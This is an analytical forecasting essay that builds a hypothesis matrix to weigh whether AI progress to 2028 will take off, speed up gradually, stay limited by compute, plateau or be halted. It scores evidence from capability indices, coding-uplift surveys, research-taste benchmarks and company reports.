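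Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts at the point where AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Holding compute fixed, it estimates that software progress initially speeds up by a factor of 2 to 32 (median 8), that r is between 0.4 and 3.6 (median 1.2), and that software has room for 6 to 16 more years of progress at recent rates before it reaches its limits. Simulations with these figures give about a 60 per cent chance of compressing at least three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing at least ten.

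The 60 per cent includes futures in which progress does not accelerate after the initial speed-up. Forethought assumes that software has been doubling every three months and has supplied half of all recent progress, so three years of total progress is equivalent to six years of software progress, or 24 doublings. With an initial speed-up of 8, each doubling takes about 11 days. If r is exactly 1, that pace stays constant and the 24 doublings take nine months.

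Forethought's value of r also differs from the 0.32 calculated from Epoch's inputs, mainly because Forethought counts more things as software progress. It starts with 1.4, an estimate from computer vision. It doubles this because better training makes models smarter as well as cheaper, then raises it to 4 for improvements made after training. It then cuts r to 1.7 because hardware would stop growing, and to 1.2 because returns tend to worsen over time. Even cutting 4 by two-thirds, as in the calculation with Epoch's inputs, would leave 1.3. The argument depends largely on how many extra researchers a smarter model is worth, and Forethought admits that its answer is speculative.

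*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates efficiency improvements, which make AI cheaper to run, from capability improvements, which let it do a growing share of research tasks. Running more copies of a weak AI may not help, just as a crowd of first-year computer science students could not do the work of one outstanding researcher. In Tadepalli's model, a takeoff needs both kinds of improvement, each with a return above 1. He estimates a return of 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22), and 49 per cent of his simulations produce a self-sustaining acceleration.

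The 49 per cent figure depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten. No simulation in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth did. Tadepalli also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, and including it would probably lower the figure.

These probabilities need adjusting before they go into a matrix. Forethought's are conditional on AI having already automated research, Tadepalli's have no date, and the AI Futures Project's are conditional on no deliberate slowdown of AI. A forecaster who gives takeoff a 30 per cent chance without a deliberate slowdown, and sees a 10 per cent chance of an imposed slowdown that would prevent it, should enter 27 per cent (0.9 × 0.3).

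### The case for a plateau

Under the plateau hypothesis, something other than a shortage of chips holds progress back, and data is the best candidate. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. Companies have replaced some of this text by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. This works in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check answers quickly. In biology and many other fields, feedback comes from the physical world and is slower, noisier and more expensive.

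Progress could also plateau because current methods stop yielding gains. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa of the AI evaluation non-profit METR, describes what this would involve. Growth in compute and staff would slow around 2030, nobody would find a better architecture, and companies would have nothing new worth scaling up. So far they have scaled up training on text, training on human feedback, training for long tasks and the time models spend thinking. Kwa thinks that finding one or two more things to scale up could keep progress going.

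Kokotajlo finds it especially plausible that current AI can't keep learning after training and that it needs far more data than people do. He is otherwise unimpressed by arguments about AI's limits, because AI has overcome one supposed limit after another for a decade. That record counts against any forecast of an imminent plateau, though it can't rule out a real limit.

Timing is the weakest part of the case for a plateau. The data shortage would begin to matter after 2028, and Kwa's wall would arrive around 2030. A plateau before the end of 2028 would require one of these problems to come early, or a different problem that nobody has described well. Kwa's wall also includes slower growth in compute, so part of it would count as compute-bound growth.

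People sometimes use "plateau" for slow diffusion, in which AI keeps improving but changes the economy only gradually. Chan and colleagues give reasons to expect this, since even superhuman AI would have to wait for laboratory experiments, supply chains and regulators. This forecast is about the use of AI and could come true at any pace of technical progress, so weak productivity figures are poor evidence for a plateau in capability.

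### Two hypotheses missing from the list

Kwa's own forecast fits none of the three labels well. He deliberately assumes that AI automates an increasing share of AI research but never all of it. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks almost instantly, people can concentrate on the rest, and their labour goes 1/(1 - f) times as far. That is a factor of 2 at 50 per cent automation and a factor of 100 at 99 per cent. But his model gives compute more weight than labour. If labour has a weight of a quarter, a hundredfold increase in it raises research output only about threefold.

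His median date for 99 per cent automation is 2032. In his model, progress becomes very fast, but growth can't feed on itself unless the inputs also accelerate. If the list of hypotheses left out this gradual speed-up, forecasters who expect AI to help a good deal would be pushed towards either takeoff or compute-bound growth.

The other missing hypothesis is an imposed halt. Kwa expects superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. A law, a war or a financial collapse could look the same on a chart as a plateau, but a forecaster would look for different warning signs.

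### Five columns to the end of 2028

*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds no consensus on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or plateau. It warns that new data may not settle the question, because the rival views rest on different assumptions about how AI research works. This is a good reason to define the hypotheses by what happens, since people who disagree about causes can still check that.

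The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many tests into a single score, could serve as a measure. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, and the AI Futures Project puts the recent trend at 15 points a year. At that rate, the best model would score about 196 in two years.

To separate AI's contribution from that of more chips, the forecaster needs to ask how much the index should have risen given the growth in compute. METR's model has compute growing 2.6-fold a year until 2029. If 15 points go with that growth, then:

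expected gain = 15 × log(growth in compute) / log(2.6)

The adjusted pace is the actual gain divided by the expected gain. Suppose that in 2028 compute grows fourfold and the index rises by an exceptional 22 points. The expected gain is also about 22, so the adjusted pace is 1 and progress has only kept up with compute. If compute instead grows 1.7-fold and the index rises by 15 points, the expected gain is about 8 and the adjusted pace is 1.8. Progress looks ordinary on a chart, but something besides compute is driving it.

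The forecaster first checks for an imposed halt and uses the adjusted pace for 2028 only if there was none.

| Column | What happens | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Imposed halt | Law, war, financial collapse or another outside cause stops or sharply slows progress | The event keeps leading developers from training larger models for at least six months, and the index gains under 7.5 points in 2028 |
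| Takeoff | AI speeds up its own development, and the gains feed on themselves | Adjusted pace of 3 or more, and higher in the second half of 2028 than in the first |
| Gradual speed-up | AI makes research faster, but the gains do not feed on themselves | Adjusted pace above 1.5, without meeting both tests for takeoff |
| Compute-bound growth | AI improves at a pace set by the supply of compute | Adjusted pace from 0.5 to 1.5 |
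| Plateau | Progress falls well behind the growth in compute | Adjusted pace below 0.5 |

Every outcome now belongs in exactly one column. A chip shortage caused by a war would count as an imposed halt if it stopped large training runs, while one caused by slow factory construction would leave the adjusted pace near 1 and count as compute-bound growth. A pause agreed among the companies would count as a halt, because the obstacle would not be technical. If compute barely grew, the expected gain would approach zero and the ratio would become meaningless, so the forecaster should never set the expected gain below 7.5 points.

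The threshold of 3 matches Forethought's three years of progress in one year. Takeoff has a second test because, as the nine-month example showed, a single jump can reach that speed without any feedback. The other cut-offs are judgement calls, set wide enough that one unusually good or bad model should not change the column. Lowering the 1.5 cut-off to 1.3 would matter, however. In the earlier calculation with growing compute and automated research, total growth in effective compute rises from 2.4 to 3.1 a year, an adjusted pace of about 1.3. The current rule counts that as compute-bound growth, although AI is doing all the research.

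The boundaries have other weaknesses. A takeoff that began in October 2028 would probably count as a gradual speed-up, because the columns cover only what has happened by the deadline. The 15-point trend already includes whatever help AI gave researchers in 2026, so only further help changes the adjusted pace. An index can also stall because its questions have become too easy for the models, which would look like a plateau. Outsiders have to estimate companies' compute, so the 2.6-fold baseline and the 2028 figure should come from the same source. The half-year test for takeoff is the noisiest, since releasing one model in June instead of July could reverse the result.

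### Why "none of the above" can't have a column

Forecasters could not fill in a sixth column for "everything else", though they may want one because the future often surprises people. As with Demski's "not H", they would have to say what "everything else" includes before they could work out how likely a chip shortage or a failed training run would be under it.

Under ACH scoring, the column would get no minuses because it is vague, so it would beat every hypothesis that had ruled anything out. If the analyst used likelihoods instead, they would have to invent a number for each cell, and the column's final probability would reflect only those invented numbers.

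A column for other outcomes would hold little, because any outcome that outsiders can measure falls within the boundaries of one of the five hypotheses. It would mainly cover futures in which the measurement fails, for example because a laboratory hides its best systems. A forecaster can allow for these outside the matrix by holding back some probability, say 10 per cent, and sharing the other 90 among the columns in proportion. A column that the matrix puts at 40 per cent would then get 36.

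The size of the reserve is a guess, since there are too few past AI scenarios to estimate it from experience. A run of evidence that is improbable under all five columns would be a reason to raise it and to look for a hypothesis that would have predicted the evidence. That hypothesis can have its own column once someone can describe it well enough to say which observations it would rule out.

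## Which evidence from 2025 and 2026 separates the scenarios

The five columns describe how fast AI improves in 2028, but the evidence comes from 2025 and 2026. Each cell therefore gives the probability of an observation in a world that ends up in that column in 2028. This gap makes almost every row less useful for separating the scenarios, because a takeoff that begins in the spring of 2028 could look quite ordinary in the autumn of 2026, and so could a plateau that sets in once training data runs short.

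A law, a war or a financial crash could impose a halt on any of the other four futures, so an observation about AI's abilities is about as probable before a halt as it is on average across the other four columns. The forecaster can fill in most of the halt column with that average and estimate separately only the rows that concern politics or money.

### Rising investment, a row to delete

People who argue about AI's future often cite the money going into it. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects $4 trillion of investment related to data centres by 2030 (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026).

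Record investment fits all five scenarios, so the analyst should move it to the separate list that Heuer recommends for evidence that doesn't distinguish between hypotheses. Companies would spend heavily on the way to a takeoff, compute-bound growth or a gradual speed-up, because spending keeps the supply of computing power growing. A plateau is defined here as a period when progress falls behind the growth in compute, so it also requires continued spending. Record investment is if anything slightly more likely before a halt caused by a financial collapse, since crashes tend to follow booms.

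Investors read the same benchmark results and forecasts as everyone else, so their spending largely repeats evidence already in the matrix. A sharp fall in investment would merit its own row, though, because it is much more likely if a financial collapse is coming than if one is not.

### The trend in what models can do

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the most convenient record of the trend. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. The earliest of them, o1-mini, scored about 137. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released by the end of September 2026, scored 29 points higher, so one of the newest models is still on the same line after about two years.

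Under compute-bound growth, the index should rise in a straight line for as long as compute grows steadily. A straight line is only slightly less likely before a takeoff or a gradual speed-up, because AI's contribution would show up late. It is somewhat less likely before a plateau, because a slowdown within two years would often begin with smaller gains from each new model, and the index shows no such decline in gains. This row therefore separates compute-bound growth from a plateau better than from the other scenarios, but only weakly.

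The index also shows a weakness in the columns. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, so the pace more than doubled when companies found something new to scale up. Another such discovery in 2028 could push progress into the gradual speed-up column even if AI's help with research played no part. The earlier jump did not appear on every test. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and suggests that companies had not focused their recent training on tasks of that kind.

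METR's time horizon is a narrower measure. It is the length of software task, judged by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. The horizon grows about 4.5-fold in a year if it doubles every 5.5 months, and 8-fold if it doubles every 4 months.

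The pace has probably been steady since 2024, and earlier estimates understated it. The revised estimate resembles the acceleration a takeoff would bring, but part of the revision came from METR's switch to a new version of its test, and part came from a fresh analysis of existing data. The newly tested models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, continued a fast trend that began in 2024. If so, time horizons and the Epoch index provide the same evidence about the same models and belong in one row.

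### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem. A committee of outside experts accepted the proof in November. Its members, Douglas, Gross and colleagues, complained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that the earlier human work behind the proof had not received proper credit.

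On the same day, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes the hypothesis, and reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. In November, mathematicians and AI also settled the Riemann hypothesis.

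These results count against a plateau, because models near one would be less likely to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. But a plateau remains possible. Companies can keep training models on checkable mathematics after they run short of text, so mathematics could be the last field to stall.

The results hardly separate takeoff from compute-bound growth. Mathematics needs few experiments, so a large supply of AI labour can make a lot of progress there without extra chips, whereas AI research needs many experiments. If chips limit the pace of AI research, as compute-bound growth supposes, AI should get ahead in mathematics first. A takeoff would also produce AI that proves hard theorems. The row is about equally probable under takeoff, gradual speed-up and compute-bound growth, and clearly less probable under a plateau.

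### Marking reality against *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project checks its own takeoff scenario against events. In spring 2026 it judged that the world was moving at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and by the summer it judged the pace to be 70 to 90 per cent, depending on which measures it counted and how it combined them. AI that can replace a company's human programmers would arrive in mid-2027 at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60 per cent.

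The rise from 65 per cent is less informative than it looks, because the project dropped some predictions for 2025 from the later comparison, and the people who graded the scenario also wrote it. The scenario predicted that the Chinese government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which the project thinks has not happened. It also overestimated how much the public would care about AI, according to a survey.

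The figure of 70 to 90 per cent does little to separate takeoff from compute-bound growth. The part of the story that can be checked so far, from its publication in April 2025 to mid-2026, is mostly fast and steady improvement, and compute-bound growth predicts much the same. The two scenarios diverge later, when the story has AI taking over the research. The result is somewhat less likely if a plateau is approaching, so the row separates takeoff from a plateau, much as the maths results do.

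### How much AI already helps with AI research

The difference between takeoff and compute-bound growth should show up first inside the AI companies. But Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not reflect how far these companies have automated their research.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that, as of October 2026, AI had not significantly accelerated the company's research from end to end, and that humans remained involved even where AI had taken over parts of the work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

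That 88 per cent is consistent with a wide range of speed-ups. If AI did the other 12 per cent of the work alone and saved no time on the rest, human labour would go 1/0.88, or 1.14, times as far. Labour has a weight of a third in the research-returns model, so software progress would be about 4 per cent faster. If AI also halved the human time on the remaining changes, labour would go 2.3 times as far and software would improve about 30 per cent faster. Even a 30 per cent speed-up might be hard to see in an index over a few months, so "no significant acceleration" doesn't rule out a good deal of help from AI.

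We would expect this finding in 2026 under compute-bound growth or a plateau. It is less probable before a gradual speed-up and least probable before a takeoff, so it best separates compute-bound growth from takeoff. The difference in probability is modest, because even a coding uplift of 2, Kokotajlo's estimate, would not greatly speed up a company's progress.

Estimates of coding uplift range widely. METR's study found that AI made software developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, which METR thought was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 reported an average uplift of 4x. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, privately estimated 1.7x for all labour in AI research, not just coding.

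The disagreement matters less for the current pace than it seems to. If coding takes half of researchers' time (an invented share), an uplift of 1.1 makes their labour about 1.05 times as productive, and an uplift of 4 makes it 1.6 times as productive. With the same weight on labour, software progress would speed up by 2 per cent in the first case and 17 per cent in the second, a difference nobody could confidently detect from outside.

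The growth in uplift may be better evidence than its level, because staff who consistently overrate their tools would inflate the level but not necessarily the growth rate. Anthropic's survey figure rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the part above 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthens the doubling time to 3.5 months because the latest answers reflect Claude Mythos Preview, which was well above Anthropic's usual trend.

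According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI counts 3.1 workdays of AI agent labour for every eight hours of human labour in its research organisation, up from less than one in June 2026. If an agent's day were worth a person's day, OpenAI's research labour would have roughly quadrupled, and its software should be improving about 60 per cent faster. GPT-6 Astra is still on the old trend line. One possible reason is that models released by September would reflect little of the summer's work, but the more likely explanation is that an agent's day is worth much less than a person's. Agents repeat work, explore dead ends and wait for experiments, and a count of workdays includes all of that.

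A takeoff or gradual speed-up by 2028 almost requires coding uplift to be rising fast now. A fast rise is also compatible with compute-bound growth, because AI could write all the code while chips limit the pace of progress. It is least likely if a plateau is coming, though good tools can keep spreading through a company after the models stop improving. The row therefore separates takeoff from a plateau most clearly, with compute-bound growth in between.

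### Better experiments in place of more chips

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how far better-chosen experiments can make up for a shortage of chips. They measured how much experimental compute a model needs to reach the same result as a human expert.

Each test uses two AI agents, a Researcher and a Coder. The Researcher is the model under test. It decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, but cannot write or run the experiment code. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code and reports back. Each run gets 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The eight tasks include choosing training data and fine-tuning models, and Jaffe and Sherburn keep the task details secret so that no model can train on them. At least two of 24 human experts attempted each task with the same Coder and budgets, and the Researcher is judged against the best human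 attempt.

A model has a compute multiplier of 2 if it needs half the chip time a human expert needs to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.4. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The multiplier for frontier models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that.

This may be the most informative row in the matrix for the dispute between takeoff and compute-bound growth. AI that gets twice as much out of each experiment helps a company about as much as chips that run twice as fast. If the multiplier kept doubling every three months in the companies' own research, chips would soon stop being the limit that compute-bound growth assumes. As an illustration, Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model. This raised the probability that better research taste alone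 sets off an accelerating takeoff from 51 to 88 per cent, and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these figures naive extrapolations.

Several other results from the same study favour compute-bound growth:

- The models' final scores, regardless of how much compute they used, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no break in December 2025.
- In half of the tasks the researchers also ran a version that hid the scoring method, as real research often does. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54.
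- Models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from random variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.
- Models are getting better at predicting experimental results before running them, but on the current trend they will not close 90 per cent of the gap to the best possible predictions until October 2030.

The first of these may not contradict the fast doubling. If each gain in score takes much more compute than the last, a small improvement in score is equivalent to a large reduction in compute. The hidden-score result is based on only four tasks, and the experts never tried the harder version. Opus 4.5's multiplier fell by a similar proportion, so the change lowers the level of the trend but gives no reason to think it grows more slowly.

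None of the models' 540 submissions contained an invented component, meaning one with no precedent in the literature. Most combined existing methods. The human experts' submissions contained no invented components either, so the result reflects the tasks more than a gap between people and AI. New ideas probably matter more in frontier research than in 40 hours on one chip.

TasteVal also gives the model its problem, whereas researchers have to choose theirs. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. On 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60 per cent of the time. The researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77 per cent of the time, and chance would give 50 per cent. The researchers' preferences could be wrong, but of the two tests only *TASTE* covers the choice of problem, and the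 models did badly on it.

The sudden speed-up in compute efficiency is quite probable if AI is heading toward a takeoff or a gradual speed-up. It is less probable under compute-bound growth or a plateau, but still possible, because a skill that improves on small, quickly checked tasks may not carry over to training runs on thousands of chips. The row separates takeoff from compute-bound growth best, and it points the opposite way from DeepMind's report.

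### Chips, electricity and the law

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, projects that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 under governments' stated policies. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the growth. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026), so the projection implies growth of about 16 per cent a year. Slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are holding back the buildout, according to Asianet Newsable's report. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can now support.

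These shortages don't strongly support compute-bound growth, because they appear whenever demand grows faster than factories and power lines, which would also happen early in a takeoff. Frontier training can also grow faster than the electricity supply for some years, because newer chips do more work per unit of power and the leading companies take a larger share of them.

The chip shortage is a cause of the outcome, so we should follow Pope and Jøsang and ask how probable each hypothesis is given the shortage. Scarce chips count heavily against takeoff only if labour is a poor substitute for compute. Measurements of how well labour substitutes for compute conflict, so the row should move only a little probability from takeoff to compute-bound growth. It hardly changes the odds of a plateau, because the columns measure progress relative to compute, and a shortage slows both progress and compute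 growth.

None of the rows so far concerns the halt column. One that might is the growing demand within the AI industry for limits on its speed. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has published a second essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which lists five things that AI legislation should include. A company head is more likely to write this if governments will stop large training runs in 2028 than if they will not. But most proposed laws fail, and a halt caused by war or financial collapse could happen without any such essay. An executive who expected a takeoff might also write it. The essay is less likely before a plateau, when AI would alarm people less, so the row separates an imposed halt from a plateau.

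### When companies report on themselves

About six weeks after DeepMind's report, the lab's chief appeared to contradict it. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu described recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI agents already control part of the computing power that DeepMind uses to develop new models, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026).

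Both statements could be true. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) describes AI that helps researchers design architectures, adjust settings, generate training data and find bugs. Kavukcuoglu did not say that the loop ran on its own, and this kind of help is compatible with a human being involved in 88 per cent of code changes. The statements also concern different measures, since the October report tracked a capability index and the interview was partly about the release schedule. DeepMind released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but versions of one generation that balance speed and depth differently can arrive quickly without the best of them being any better.

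Each statement also suited its setting. The October finding comes from a safety report that assesses whether the company's models have reached dangerous thresholds, and a finding of rapid self-improvement would have invited demands for stricter safeguards. The interview was with the *Financial Times*, whose readers include investors. This does not show that anyone misled anyone, but the forecaster should ask how likely the company would have been to make the same statement if it were false. An executive with several new models to promote might credit self-improvement under almost any scenario, so the remark has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The report deserves more weight because it gives a checkable figure and because saying that AI had not sped up its research did not help the company with investors.

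Outside tests can verify some of what companies report about their models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave the model 53 on its own index, 23 points above the last Google model of the same class, released more than seven months earlier. DeepMind had said that Argon was above its trend, and credited more computing power and organisational investment. The outside score confirms the jump but doesn't show what caused it. GPT-6 Astra also scored 53, so Google had caught up with a rival, which does not require an AI that improves itself.

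The Anthropic survey needs similar care because its respondents, though skilled users, work for a company that sells coding tools and were estimating their own speed. METR's figure has the opposite bias. A forecaster could enter a range for uplift, say 1.2 to 4, and check whether the ranking of the hypotheses is the same at both ends.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

Companies often keep their best models private, so the public index lags behind their actual progress, and the lag grows as progress speeds up. If the index rises 15 points a year and a company withholds a model for four months, the public record is about 5 points behind. At three times that pace, the threshold for a takeoff, it would be 15 points behind. A straight line in the public data is therefore weaker evidence against a takeoff than it appears.

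Companies also choose which evidence outsiders see. In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Mowshowitz, a commentator who follows AI week by week, put off covering the news in full until the situation was clearer. A forecaster should likewise wait before scoring it fully in the matrix. The announcement is further evidence that AI is still improving, which the mathematics already showed, but nobody outside the companies can judge how large a step it was.

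Failures are probably even harder to see. A company has good reason to announce a proof but little reason to disclose that a large training run brought disappointing gains. If one laboratory had hit a plateau, outsiders might notice only a delayed release. The evidence against a plateau is therefore the most skewed by what companies choose to announce, though it is also the most plentiful in this matrix.

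### Rows that repeat one another

Eight rows remain without the one on rising investment, but they are not all independent, because several depend on the same fact, that the best models kept improving in 2026. The table gives the hypothesis each row favours, then the one it counts against most.

| Row | Pair it separates best | Overlap with other rows |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch index and time horizons | Compute-bound growth over plateau | Judge this row first |
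| Autumn mathematics | Takeoff over plateau | Partly repeats the index |
| Pace against *AI 2027* | Takeoff over plateau | Almost entirely repeats the index and coding uplift |
| DeepMind's report | Compute-bound growth over takeoff | Little |
| Coding uplift | Takeoff over plateau | Partly repeats the index |
| TasteVal | Takeoff over compute-bound growth | Partly repeats the index |
| Chips and electricity | Compute-bound growth over takeoff | Little |
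| Calls for legal limits | Imposed halt over plateau | Partly a reaction to the other rows |

The pace of progress relative to *AI 2027* is the clearest example of evidence that repeats other rows. The AI Futures Project calculates it from measures such as benchmark scores and coding uplift, so someone who has already counted those learns almost nothing from the average. The row should stay in the matrix so that colleagues can see it, with nearly the same mark in every column. Published forecasts are an even worse choice for a row. Lifland raised his estimates of how fast research taste improves partly because of early results from TasteVal, so a forecaster who entered both TasteVal and his forecast would count those results twice.

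TasteVal overlaps less with the Epoch index than one might expect. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the compute multiplier doubled with every 15.7-point rise in the index until December 2025 and with every 4.6-point rise since. Combined with the multiplier's doubling times, these figures imply that the index rose by about 13 points a year among the models they tested before the break and by about 18 points a year after it. General capability sped up slightly, if at all, while efficiency in using experiments improved more than four times as fast as before. This comparison is rough because the intervals around both trends are wide, but TasteVal does seem to measure something that the index misses, so it should be marked separately.

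Four of the eight rows bear mainly on the plateau, but most of their force comes from a single underlying fact. An analyst who scored them separately would count that fact against the plateau several times. Three other rows bear on takeoff versus compute-bound growth, and they don't all favor the same one. None of the eight does much to separate takeoff from a gradual speed-up, because no measurement made in 2026 directly tests whether the gains lead to further gains.

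## A worked matrix for December 2026

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 can shift a forecaster's odds but can't settle which scenario is right. The matrix below uses the five columns and eight rows already described. Every rating and likelihood in it is an illustrative judgment, and another forecaster could reasonably change many of them.

### The ratings

| Evidence | Takeoff | Gradual speed-up | Compute-bound growth | Plateau | Imposed halt |
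|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch index and time horizons on trend | +1 | +1 | +2 | -1 | 0 |
| Autumn mathematics | +1 | +1 | +1 | -1 | 0 |
| Coding uplift rising fast | +2 | +2 | 0 | -1 | 0 |
| Pace against *AI 2027* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepMind's report of no significant acceleration | -1 | -1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| TasteVal's gains in compute efficiency | +1 | +1 | -1 | -1 | 0 |
| Shortages of chips and electricity | -1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
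| Calls for legal limits | 0 | 0 | 0 | -1 | +1 |
| **Inconsistency score** | **-2** | **-1** | **-1** | **-5** | **0** |

No cell has a -2, because nothing on the list would be close to impossible under any column. Several of the other marks are open to dispute:

- DeepMind's report under takeoff (-1). Someone could argue for -2, because a leading laboratory two years from a takeoff ought to notice something. Someone else could argue for 0, because a takeoff that starts in 2028 need not show in 2026.
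- TasteVal under compute-bound growth (-1). A sceptic could mark this 0, since the models' final scores kept improving at their old pace and only their efficiency sped up.
- Coding uplift under compute-bound growth (0). A fast rise is compatible with this column, but the column does not predict it.
- Mathematics under a plateau (-1). This could be 0 for anyone who thinks mathematics will be the last field to stall.
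- Shortages under takeoff (-1). The mark assumes that labour is a poor substitute for compute, on which the measurements conflict.
- Calls for legal limits under an imposed halt (+1). This rests mainly on one executive's essay, and most proposed laws fail.

Heuer's rule surprisingly ranks an imposed halt as the most likely outcome, with compute-bound growth and a gradual speed-up tied for second, takeoff fourth and a plateau last. The halt has no minuses because seven of the eight rows have no particular bearing on whether a war, a law or a crash will stop AI development, and ACH treats a hypothesis that the evidence hardly bears on as if it had passed every test.

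### From marks to likelihoods

The next table replaces each mark with the probability of seeing the evidence if that column correctly describes 2028. Each probability is conditional on the rows above it, to avoid counting the same fact more than once. For example, the mathematics row gives the probability of the autumn's results given that the index was on trend.

| Evidence | Takeoff | Gradual speed-up | Compute-bound growth | Plateau | Imposed halt |
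|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch index and time horizons | 65% | 70% | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Autumn mathematics | 50% | 50% | 45% | 30% | 45% |
| Coding uplift | 80% | 75% | 60% | 40% | 65% |
| Pace against *AI 2027* | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| DeepMind's report | 45% | 55% | 75% | 80% | 65% |
| TasteVal | 50% | 45% | 25% | 20% | 35% |
| Chips and electricity | 70% | 75% | 80% | 75% | 75% |
| Calls for legal limits | 45% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 55% |

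Every figure in the halt column except the last is the average of the other four in its row, rounded to the nearest five. The row for pace against *AI 2027* has the same figure in every column because it repeats the index and the uplift figures.

The row on shortages needed a different approach because a shortage is a cause of the outcome, not an effect. Its likelihoods are based on a judgment that news of a shortage should cut the odds of takeoff against compute-bound growth by about an eighth. Any two likelihoods in a ratio of 7 to 8 have that effect, so the row uses 70 per cent for takeoff and 80 per cent for compute-bound growth.

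Multiplying down the takeoff column gives 0.65 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.45 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.45, or about 18.4 in a thousand. This leaves out the *AI 2027* row, which is the same in every column. The other columns come to 19.5 for a gradual speed-up, 13.0 for compute-bound growth, 2.2 for a plateau and 17.8 for an imposed halt. The evidence therefore favours takeoff over compute-bound growth by only 1.4 to 1, and compute-bound growth over a plateau by 6 to 1.

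### Two sets of priors

The priors should come from forecasts made before the evidence, or the forecaster will count that evidence twice. This rules out some of the newest forecasts. The August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, for example, draws on the same coding uplift figures as the third row.

The best source for the sceptical prior on takeoff is a pilot survey that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. The respondents were eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions on other subjects. They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. That would be a tripling of the pace, which is close to the threshold for the takeoff column. The median estimate was 20 per cent among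 the experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters.

The survey does not match the column exactly. It counted growth from extra chips as well as from better software, although both groups thought a sharp speed-up in chips unlikely. It also covered two years, while the column covers one, and did not ask whether the gains led to further gains.

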